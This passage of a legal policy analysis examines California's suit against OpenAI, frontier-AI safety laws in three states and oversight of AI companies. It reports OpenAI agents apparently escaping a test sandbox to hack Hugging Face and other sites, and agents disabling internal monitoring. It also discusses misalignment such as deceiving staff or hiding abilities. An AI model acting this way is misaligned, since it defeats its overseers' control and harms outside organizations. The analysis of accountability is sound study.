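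Even if most of the cases were minor, the total makes it harder for OpenAI to describe the attack as a freak accident. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", so he needs evidence of what OpenAI knew before July. OpenAI's agents took data from the Australian sites in June, but Bonta says OpenAI and others identified the similar attacks only after the one on Hugging Face. A break-in that nobody noticed at the time is good evidence of poor monitoring but weak evidence that OpenAI had been warned.

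The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would mean employees took a known risk, while missing them would be carelessness, which is less damning but may be easier to prove.

### The Unfair Competition Law claim

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state can win by proving any one of the three.

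A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. Bonta cites OpenAI's assurances that it conducted experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to contain the models. He also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. These claims are easier to check than a slogan that safety is "core to our mission", because records should show who or what was watching the agents, and OpenAI's admission about monitoring already helps the state.

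The law can cover what a company says about how it makes its products. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court let a suit under this law proceed over Nike's statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. OpenAI could reply that customers don't choose a chatbot because of the company's internal experiments, but businesses that give OpenAI's agents access to their computers have an obvious reason to care whether the company can control those agents.

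To prove that a practice was unlawful, the state has to show that the practice broke another law. According to International Business Times UK, the state claims that OpenAI allowed agents to access other organizations' systems without authorization. That would be hard to prove under Section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's main computer crime statute, because it generally applies to people who knowingly access a system without permission. An agent is not legally a person, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. The state would have to argue that knowingly running a dangerous test was enough, or rely on a law that doesn't require intent.

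California courts often decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against the company's reasons for it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models while training and experimenting with them. OpenAI has a good reason to do this in some tests, because testing a model trained to refuse hacking requests would show little about how well it can hack. The state has a stronger argument about containment, because a weak sandbox and patchy monitoring save time and money but don't make a test more informative.

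Bonta also has an advantage over private plaintiffs. A public interest law nonprofit had already sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. In California, a private party suing for unfair competition must have lost money or property, and one suing over a public nuisance must have suffered a special injury. The attorney general doesn't have to meet either requirement.

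### The public nuisance claim

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable.

| What California must prove | Its argument | How OpenAI could respond |
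|---|---|---|
| Interference with health, safety or property | The agents disrupted organizations and services that Californians use | The known intrusions were short, and some of the victims were abroad |
| An effect on a considerable number of people | Any computer connected to the internet could be a target | A possible attack has not yet affected anyone |
| Substantial and unreasonable harm | The harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing | Testing dangerous abilities protects the public |
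| OpenAI's responsibility | OpenAI built and ran the agents, and could have foreseen the attack | The attack was unprecedented |

The third element depends on what the judge compares. If the judge compares testing a model's hacking ability with not testing it, OpenAI has a strong case, because releasing an untested model exposes the public to unknown dangers. Bonta wants the judge to compare careless testing with careful testing. OpenAI would then have to explain what society gained from the missing safeguards, and lower costs or a faster release would be a poor answer.

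The number of people affected is a bigger problem for the state. The confirmed victims are mostly organizations, and the worst dangers Bonta describes, such as attacks on hospitals and power grids, have not happened. A court can stop a threatened nuisance, but it will want evidence that the harm is likely. The 80 losses of control could provide that evidence if the records show that agents repeatedly reached outside systems, but they would be much less useful if most of the agents stayed inside OpenAI's network.

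### What California is asking for

Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, disgorgement of profits, and the return of any money or property OpenAI gained through unfair competition. He also wants a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. Disgorgement could be worth more, but the state would have to show which profits came from unsafe testing, and OpenAI was not selling the experimental models.

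The injunction is therefore the most important request. It would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because OpenAI would have to hand over evidence. A settlement could end the case before much of that evidence became public.

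No hearing or ruling in California's case appears on the public record. In late November, Bonta still described the suit as newly filed, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### What a claim under the MOU would have added

Bonta did not sue for breach of his 2025 MOU with the OpenAI Foundation. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its introduction does not mention the MOU. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition had asked him in May to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

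Bonta could prove a breach without showing that OpenAI misled or endangered anyone. His simplest claim would be that OpenAI failed in its duty to give the state timely information about its operations. If OpenAI answered his questions with blog posts and redacted messages, as he alleges, a judge could order it to answer them properly. He could also have asked whether the directors considered only the mission when they dealt with the early warning signs, and whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee. Disputes under the MOU go to the court where he filed, so he could have combined all the claims in one case.

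But a breach claim would have done little to change the tests, because the MOU sets no standard for containing or monitoring a model. The two claims he chose also let him sue the PBC, which never signed the MOU, for its own conduct. He could still ask to add a breach claim if the evidence supports one.

Bonta has sued the Foundation, which he also supervises as a charity. He is responsible for protecting its assets, but any penalty it paid would come out of them. If he wins, he will have a good reason to seek the money from the PBC and ask the Foundation only for changes in conduct.

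### OpenAI's answer that every laboratory has the problem

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. NPR reported that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, which partly supports his claim.

In American law, a company can't excuse carelessness just by showing that its competitors are careless too. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. Pusateri's answer could even hurt OpenAI, because if every major laboratory knows that agents sometimes escape, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an escape.

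The answer is more persuasive as an argument against a strict injunction. If no developer can reliably contain its most capable models, a judge would be ordering OpenAI to do something nobody yet knows how to do. An order against one company could also slow its work while competitors ran the same tests. Bonta has partly answered the complaint about being singled out. In September he said he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, though Myrow notes that these can take years.

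OpenAI could also quote Bonta. In September, he and other attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large models and their developers, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI could argue that this is a job for legislators, who can write one rule for every company. Bonta would reply that the public needs protection in the meantime, and that judges dealt with dangerous activities long before agencies regulated them.

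### What happened when states used nuisance law before

States have used public nuisance claims against whole industries for about three decades, often to win settlements rather than rulings. Mississippi included a nuisance claim when it sued tobacco companies in 1994. A federal judge dismissed Texas's nuisance claim against the industry in 1997, and the national settlement a year later left the theory largely untested. The tobacco cases show that a coalition of states can put enormous pressure on an industry, but they are little help in judging whether California's claim is legally sound.

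The opioid cases produced more rulings, and some went badly for the states. In 2019, an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the state's opioid crisis. Oklahoma's supreme court reversed the decision in 2021. It held that nuisance law did not cover the making, marketing and sale of a lawful drug, partly because the company could not control how people used its pills after selling them. It also did not want judges making policy that belonged to the legislature. In 2024, Ohio's supreme court held that a state product liability statute barred similar claims against pharmacies.

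California law is more favorable to public plaintiffs. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. A federal judge applying California law in 2022 found that Walgreens had contributed to San Francisco's opioid crisis by filling suspicious prescriptions without proper checks. But in 2021 a state judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance case against opioid manufacturers because the local governments had not proved that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions.

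New Mexico's $567 million order against Meta was a major success for nuisance law in the social media cases, but it concerned harm to people who used Meta's products. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) suggest in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Meta's August settlement with the states may have encouraged attorneys general to pursue other large technology companies.

The testing case differs from most of these because OpenAI had control over its agents. A drug company sells pills to distributors, and doctors and patients then decide what to do with them. OpenAI had sold nothing to Hugging Face, and it was supervising the agents itself, or should have been. The facts are closer to a traditional nuisance, such as a factory leaking chemicals into a river. The Walgreens case is also a useful comparison because the judge faulted the company for failing to monitor its own operations.

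OpenAI can argue that nuisance law is suited to a continuing condition that a court can identify and remove. Lead paint stays on a wall until someone removes it, but the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards, so the judge might find nothing left to abate. If Bonta then asked for general rules on future experiments, his request would look more like the policymaking that Oklahoma's supreme court refused to do. Bonta would therefore need evidence that the danger continues. OpenAI's own report that agents had disabled monitoring after the summer would help him, even though those agents were working inside the company and were not part of the same tests.

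### Could a court supervise AI development?

Florida and Arkansas have asked for broader control over development than California has. Florida did so in its September motion for a temporary injunction, and Arkansas did so in its October suit.

| State | What it wants | What a judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safer testing, with better monitoring and containment | Which safeguards are good enough for each kind of test |
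| Florida | No new models without independent safeguards and approval | Who gives approval, and by what standard |
| Arkansas | Limits on advanced testing and self-improving models | Which tests and models the limits cover |

California's request would be the easiest for a court to supervise. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor every test of hacking ability, keep the records, stop the test if an agent gets online, and notify the state and the victim within a fixed time. An outside expert could check compliance from the records, and the judge wouldn't have to decide whether a model was safe in general. But an order that just told OpenAI to "test safely" would fail, because a court can't punish a company for disobeying an injunction unless the company could tell what it required.

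Florida's request would give far more power to whoever approved the models. No federal agency licenses new AI models, so the judge would have to appoint someone or let the parties choose. Either way, that person would need a standard for rejecting a model. Florida's nuisance claim supports the request better than its advertising claims do, but a judge could protect Floridians from a dangerous chatbot without controlling every model OpenAI develops.

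The ban Arkansas has requested on recursive self-improvement would be hard to define. Bonta's complaint describes recursive self-improvement as a process in which AI models build the next generation of models. Engineers can use a model to fix a few lines of code, design an experiment or run most of a training project, and all three could help produce its successor. A ban that covered small code fixes would stop ordinary software work, while companies might easily avoid a ban on fully automated development by keeping one employee nominally in charge. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued in October share lawyers and large parts of their complaints, so the other seven could quickly copy Arkansas's request if a judge granted it.

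Private plaintiffs made a similar request in June 2023, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. They asked a federal court to freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products and halt their development until the company added safeguards and an independent council to approve the products' uses. OpenAI kept releasing models. No public record shows a ruling on Florida's motion or Arkansas's request.

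Courts have managed complicated companies before, usually by appointing a monitor or special master to do the daily work and report back. But courts are slow. In a federal racketeering case, a judge ordered tobacco companies in 2006 to publish statements correcting their past deceptions, and appeals over the wording and other terms delayed the first newspaper advertisements until 2017. By contrast, OpenAI's pause in training lasted less than a week. An injunction that named particular models or security tools could be out of date before the appeals ended, so the judge would have to base it on lasting duties, such as keeping records and reporting escapes, and authorize the monitor to update the technical details.

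Several judges supervising the same laboratory could also give it conflicting instructions. A monitor in San Francisco might require OpenAI to test a model's hacking ability before release, while an Arkansas judge might prohibit the test. California has the strongest claim to lead because OpenAI is based there, but its judges can't stop courts in other states from issuing their own orders.

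## State laws that make published safety promises enforceable

Consumer protection law does not generally require an AI company to publish a safety framework. If a company publishes one and breaks it, the state still has to show that this misled consumers or treated them unfairly. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, so an attorney general can sue over a broken promise even if no consumer read it.

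California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, then signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. The legislature had softened SB 53 to overcome industry opposition, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, but SB 315's framework and audit duties begin a year later.

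### Which companies and dangers the laws cover

The three laws share most of their definitions, which come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A frontier developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training that modifies the model. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers must publish a framework, and only they face the main penalties. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and avoid false statements, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to.

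The frameworks must address catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A series of suicides by individual chatbot users would not count, however many people died, because each would be a separate incident.

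### What developers must publish and report

A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets risk thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

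Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an attorney general can demand it later.

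All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement does not break the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and auditing. The table is based on the California text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

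| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Required detail | Describe how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
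| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

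### Why the Hugging Face attack probably did not have to be reported

The narrow category of "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model, or loss of control over one, that results in death or injury. Nobody was reported hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion.

The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so KQED read the exception too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes this type of test. OpenAI may still have had no duty to report, because the agents escaped by exploiting a software flaw, which is not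 clearly deception. OpenAI's later report that agents had disabled some of its monitoring fits the definition better, because it concerned ordinary work inside the company, but California would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

New York's shorter deadline would not have changed the Hugging Face case, since the state uses the same definition. But its deadline closes another gap. A California developer could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating, while in New York the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one occurred.

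Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries may be a better source of early warnings because they don't depend on anyone having been hurt. But in California a developer can choose a different reasonable schedule just by notifying the state, while in New York the state has to agree to it.

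### What the attorney general does under each law

In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. New York's law also gives that power to the attorney general and rules out private lawsuits under the act. Each law allows a suit if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Illinois also allows a suit if the developer fails to have an audit.

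The three attorneys general will learn of problems in different ways. The Illinois attorney general receives incident reports directly, must review them, and also gets a redacted copy of each audit. In New York, the reports go to the financial services office, which only has to consider passing them to the attorney general. The financial services office can also write regulations and fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a basic disclosure statement.

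In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, but employees can go straight to Attorney General Rob Bonta. SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they tell him about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Other employees, such as a marketer who learns of a broken promise, don't get the same protection under SB 53, although California's older whistleblower law might cover them. From January 2027, Bonta must publish an anonymized annual report on the disclosures he has reviewed. Illinois has similar whistleblower protections. New York dropped such protections and third-party audits from the final version of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

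### How a state would prove a violation

Proving that a developer broke its own framework should be simpler than proving deception. The state has to show that the law covers the company, that the company's framework contains a commitment about the model in question, and that the company did not keep that commitment. None of the laws requires proof that the breach was deliberate.

Each step could still cause a dispute. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so a state may need internal records to show that a less well-known company is covered. The company might also say it changed the framework before the release. Because it has 30 days to publish a change, it could rewrite a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new rule weeks later. An attorney general would answer that a company has to follow the published version until it publishes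 a new one, but none of the laws settles this.

The transparency report would usually be the first evidence, because it must describe how the developer applied its framework to that model. If a promised safeguard is missing from the report, the attorney general can subpoena test results, release approvals and the unredacted documents.

### Example: a release without a promised safeguard

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework not to release a model with a high risk rating for hacking until a monitoring system can cut off users who attack real networks. In March 2028, the developer releases such a model before the monitoring system is ready. The developer states in its transparency report that it took every step the framework requires.

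The company has broken its framework and made a false statement about following it. The table assumes that a court counts these as two violations.

| State | How the attorney general might find out | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | A protected disclosure by an employee, or a subpoena | $2 million |
| New York | A subpoena, or documents passed on by the financial services office | $4 million |
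| Illinois | A protected disclosure, a subpoena or the annual audit | $4 million |

The New York and Illinois figures assume that the false statement counts as a later violation, which has a limit of $3 million. A judge might instead apply that limit only to companies that a court has already penalized, which would make each total $2 million. Even the combined maximum of $10 million is less than four hours' revenue for a company that earns $25 billion a year.

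If the company had admitted in its report that the monitoring system wasn't ready, it would have made no false statement, and a deception claim under consumer protection law would probably fail too. But all three attorneys general could still sue the company for not following its framework. If its managers reasonably but wrongly believed the system was working, the company would have a defense to the false-statement claim but not to the claim that it didn't follow its framework.

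If the release took place in March 2027 instead, Illinois's position would be less certain. The state's duty to publish and follow a framework starts in 2028, but the penalty for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" has no separate start date. Illinois could argue that a framework published for California already counts. The developer would reply that the state can't penalize it before the duty begins.

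None of the three laws expressly lets the attorney general ask a judge to order a developer to withdraw its model. California's attorney general could seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law by treating the developer's breach as an unlawful practice, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. New York's attorney general has a comparable power under an older statute, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, but only against repeated or persistent illegality.

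### The first alleged breach

California's law faced its first public test five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework.

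The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project says the framework required these safeguards once the model reached the high level, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. OpenAI says it needed them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

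OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led the rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure this ability.

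Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model with other protections, including safety training, automated monitoring and limits on who could use its advanced abilities. These would help stop people from using the model to attack others. But they address the Midas Project's complaint only if they also met the framework's requirements for a model that might act against OpenAI's wishes.

If Bonta brought a case, a judge would first have to decide what the framework meant. OpenAI's claim that it was ambiguous would help most against an accusation of false statements, where a reasonable mistake is a defense. It would help less against an accusation that OpenAI broke the framework, because a rule does little to bind a company that can interpret it in its own favor on release day. If the safety report materially changed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI would also have needed to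 publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The allegation remains unproven, and no public record shows that the office has since brought a case over the release or cleared OpenAI.

Bonta alleges in his November lawsuit that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. An SB 53 claim over that alleged failure could carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the limit under the Unfair Competition Law. But OpenAI could reply that SB 53 enforces only its newer Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with that law.

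### Companion chatbots

California has separate laws for companion chatbots. SB 243, enacted in 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some video game characters and voice assistants. Character.AI clearly fits this definition. ChatGPT arguably does too, since it can remember a user and many people turn to it for emotional support.

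As enacted, SB 243 has three main groups of duties:

- **Self-harm:** An operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. It must publish details of the protocol on its website.
- **Disclosure:** If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly tell users that it is artificial.
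- **Minors:** If the operator knows that a user is under 18, it must say that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct.

SB 243's duties toward minors depend on the operator knowing a user's age, but the law doesn't state how confident the operator must be to count as knowing it.

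From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. This would give the state a regular count across companies, which researchers now lack. The count would not show whether users contacted the crisis service or whether the conversation had made them worse.

SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue, but it does not specifically give the attorney general that right. Injured people can seek an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Bonta would probably have to sue under the Unfair Competition Law and argue that breaking SB 243 is an unlawful business practice. New York's AI companion law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a self-harm protocol and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human, but the attorney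 general enforces it, rather than injured people, and can seek up to $15,000 a day.

California added SB 1119, on children's safety with companion chatbots, and SB 867, on toys that contain chatbots, in 2026. In October, California Attorney General Bonta said his department was ready to enforce both when they take effect. He could not use SB 1119 against anything a company did before it took effect.

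### Will companies promise less?

If a state can fine a company for breaking a promise, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove the promise or make it vague. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard: a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. The developer in the example above could have avoided every penalty by first deleting its promise and publishing a reason.

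Companies appear to be promising less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, KQED reported. OpenAI's newer framework also contains less about outside testing than its older one. But competition also gives companies a reason to promise less, and no one has shown that the fines caused these changes. A fine of $1 million is small compared with what a company could lose by delaying a major model.

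Supporters can reply that a company can't say nothing, because it must address all ten subjects and publicly justify any material change, which gives journalists and investors a chance to object. These rules are better at preventing omissions than vague statements. A company must describe how it approaches outside testing, for example, but in California it might be enough to say that it consults experts "where appropriate." New York requires companies to describe each subject "in detail," so its attorney general has a better argument that such a sentence doesn't comply. The state's financial services office can also require more information by regulation.

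Illinois's audits address a different weakness, that outsiders often can't tell whether a company kept its promises. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. However, the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough, so a company that promised very little and kept those promises could still get a good report.

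The quality of the audits is also uncertain. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other and the payment can't depend on the result. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A small group of firms that depend on a few large clients might be reluctant to criticize those clients.

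A legislature can avoid most of the problem by writing the required conduct into the law. Under SB 243, a company can't weaken the three-hour reminder by rewriting a policy. This is harder for frontier models, because a safeguard written into law may be obsolete within a year. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further, according to Fortune. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Even so, a rule that applied to every large developer would reduce the advantage a company now gains by promising less than its rivals.

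## Oversight of AI companies that no charity controls

Most AI developers have no controlling nonprofit, so no attorney general can supervise their missions as California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's. Some, such as Anthropic, are public benefit corporations with a mission in their charters, but Delaware law leaves enforcement of that mission to stockholders. An attorney general who thinks one of these companies has become careless has to use laws that apply to any business. States have used such laws against xAI, over sexual images made with its chatbot, and against Character.AI. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 gave states an unusual chance to influence the company's future.

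### Who can enforce a PBC's mission

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute does not rank these three, so a board could comply whether it delays a model for safety reasons or releases it on schedule.

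A judge would rarely overrule either board. Under the law, directors have done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. If a director has no conflict of interest, failing to balance the three interests also does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, unless the company's certificate says otherwise. This matters because a Delaware company can protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

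Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. For a company worth $500 billion, that is $10 billion of stock. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. A public offering would let many more investors sue, although the standard for directors would be just as lenient. Members of the public cannot sue, because the directors owe them no duty even if the mission is meant to benefit them.

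The statute gives the attorney general no role. An attorney general who sued over the balance would still be subject to the share requirement, which applies to every type of action.

A PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results, and an assessment. But the board chooses the standards, and the company does not have to publish the statement unless its certificate or bylaws require it. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed with California to report to the public every year.

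A PBC can also change its mission without the state's approval. Until 2020, Delaware required holders of two-thirds of the stock to approve such a change. Now a simple majority is enough, unless the company's certificate sets a higher threshold.

### Revoking a charter

Under section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke the charter of any corporation formed in the state for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its corporate powers. The court can then appoint a receiver to wind up the company. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, according to an earlier ruling quoted in the court's 1954 decision in *Young v. National Ass'n for Advancement of White People*.

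Courts rarely go this far, and only for severe and continual crimes, according to Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024). In 2018, the Court of Chancery canceled the legal existence of the companies behind Backpage, a website that repeatedly advertised prostitution and child exploitation. Open Casebook explains that these were limited liability companies and that the court used a similar provision in a separate statute. The case is only indirect evidence of how a judge would apply section 284, and it involved crimes rather than a neglected mission.

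A company that weakened its safety mission by a lawful vote would have a strong defense, since Delaware law allows companies to amend their charters. Revoking its charter would also be a poor remedy, because a receiver would have to sell the company's models and computers, possibly to a less careful buyer. A large, solvent developer would probably not believe an attorney general who threatened to shut it down over its safety policies.

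### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds special shares that let it elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, much as the OpenAI Foundation's shares do at OpenAI. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

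The trust differs from the Foundation mainly in who can hold its trustees to their duties. Anthropic describes it as a purpose trust, a legal form that serves a goal instead of named beneficiaries. The company and some large, long-term stockholders can enforce the trust, and a large enough majority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Attorneys general supervise charitable trusts, so Delaware's could argue that a trust meant to benefit humanity is charitable in substance. Anthropic could reply that this trust exists to help govern a for-profit company. No state appears to have tested the argument.

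Elon Musk's xAI no longer has a public benefit mission to enforce. It began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC, but gave up the status by May 2024 without announcing it. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which is an ordinary Texas corporation. No attorney general reviewed what these changes meant for xAI's mission, whereas OpenAI spent a year satisfying the attorneys general of two states even though its nonprofit stayed in control.

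The table shows what an attorney general could do if each company weakened its commitment to safety.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it notify a state before changing its mission? | Yes, California and Delaware | No | No |
| Who can sue over the directors' duty to the mission? | Either attorney general, through the Foundation | Stockholders with enough shares | Nobody, since it has no such duty |
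| Can California sue if it breaks its published safety framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can a state sue if it misleads consumers about safety? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose Anthropic's stockholders took away the trust's power to elect directors, and a new board then relaxed the company's rules for releasing dangerous models. California could check whether Anthropic had published its revised framework and a justification, as SB 53 requires. Any state could sue if the company kept advertising safeguards it had dropped. But if Anthropic announced the changes honestly and followed its new framework, an attorney general would have no obvious claim until the weaker rules endangered the public. A state could still subpoena records if it had legal grounds to investigate, but it could not make the company restore the trust's power.

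### Sexual images made with Grok

xAI's corporate form made little difference when users of X, Musk's social network, asked the company's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in January 2026 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter about sexualized images of adults and potentially minors, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Arizona's attorney general also opened an investigation. Another 35 attorneys general signed a letter of concern, to which *AG Chronicles* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, links.

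Sexual images of children are illegal, and California also restricts sexual images of real adults made without their consent, so these states did not need to decide what xAI's mission required or find a parent misled by an advertisement. Deciding who is responsible is harder, because a user typed each request and Grok produced the image. xAI can blame its users, but it designed the tool and could change what the tool produces.

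On 14 January, the day Bonta announced his investigation, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs on the network to show real people in revealing clothes. Bonta's letter came two days later, so it could not have caused the change. Regulators in several countries were already investigating, so the states deserve only part of the credit.

Bonta was still pressing the investigation in mid-February, after the change, and told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program in his office. The investigation produced no known penalty or settlement in its first month. Such an investigation can still lead to a lawsuit over a company's past conduct, but until then the company can decide for itself which safeguards are good enough.

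### The investigation of Character.AI

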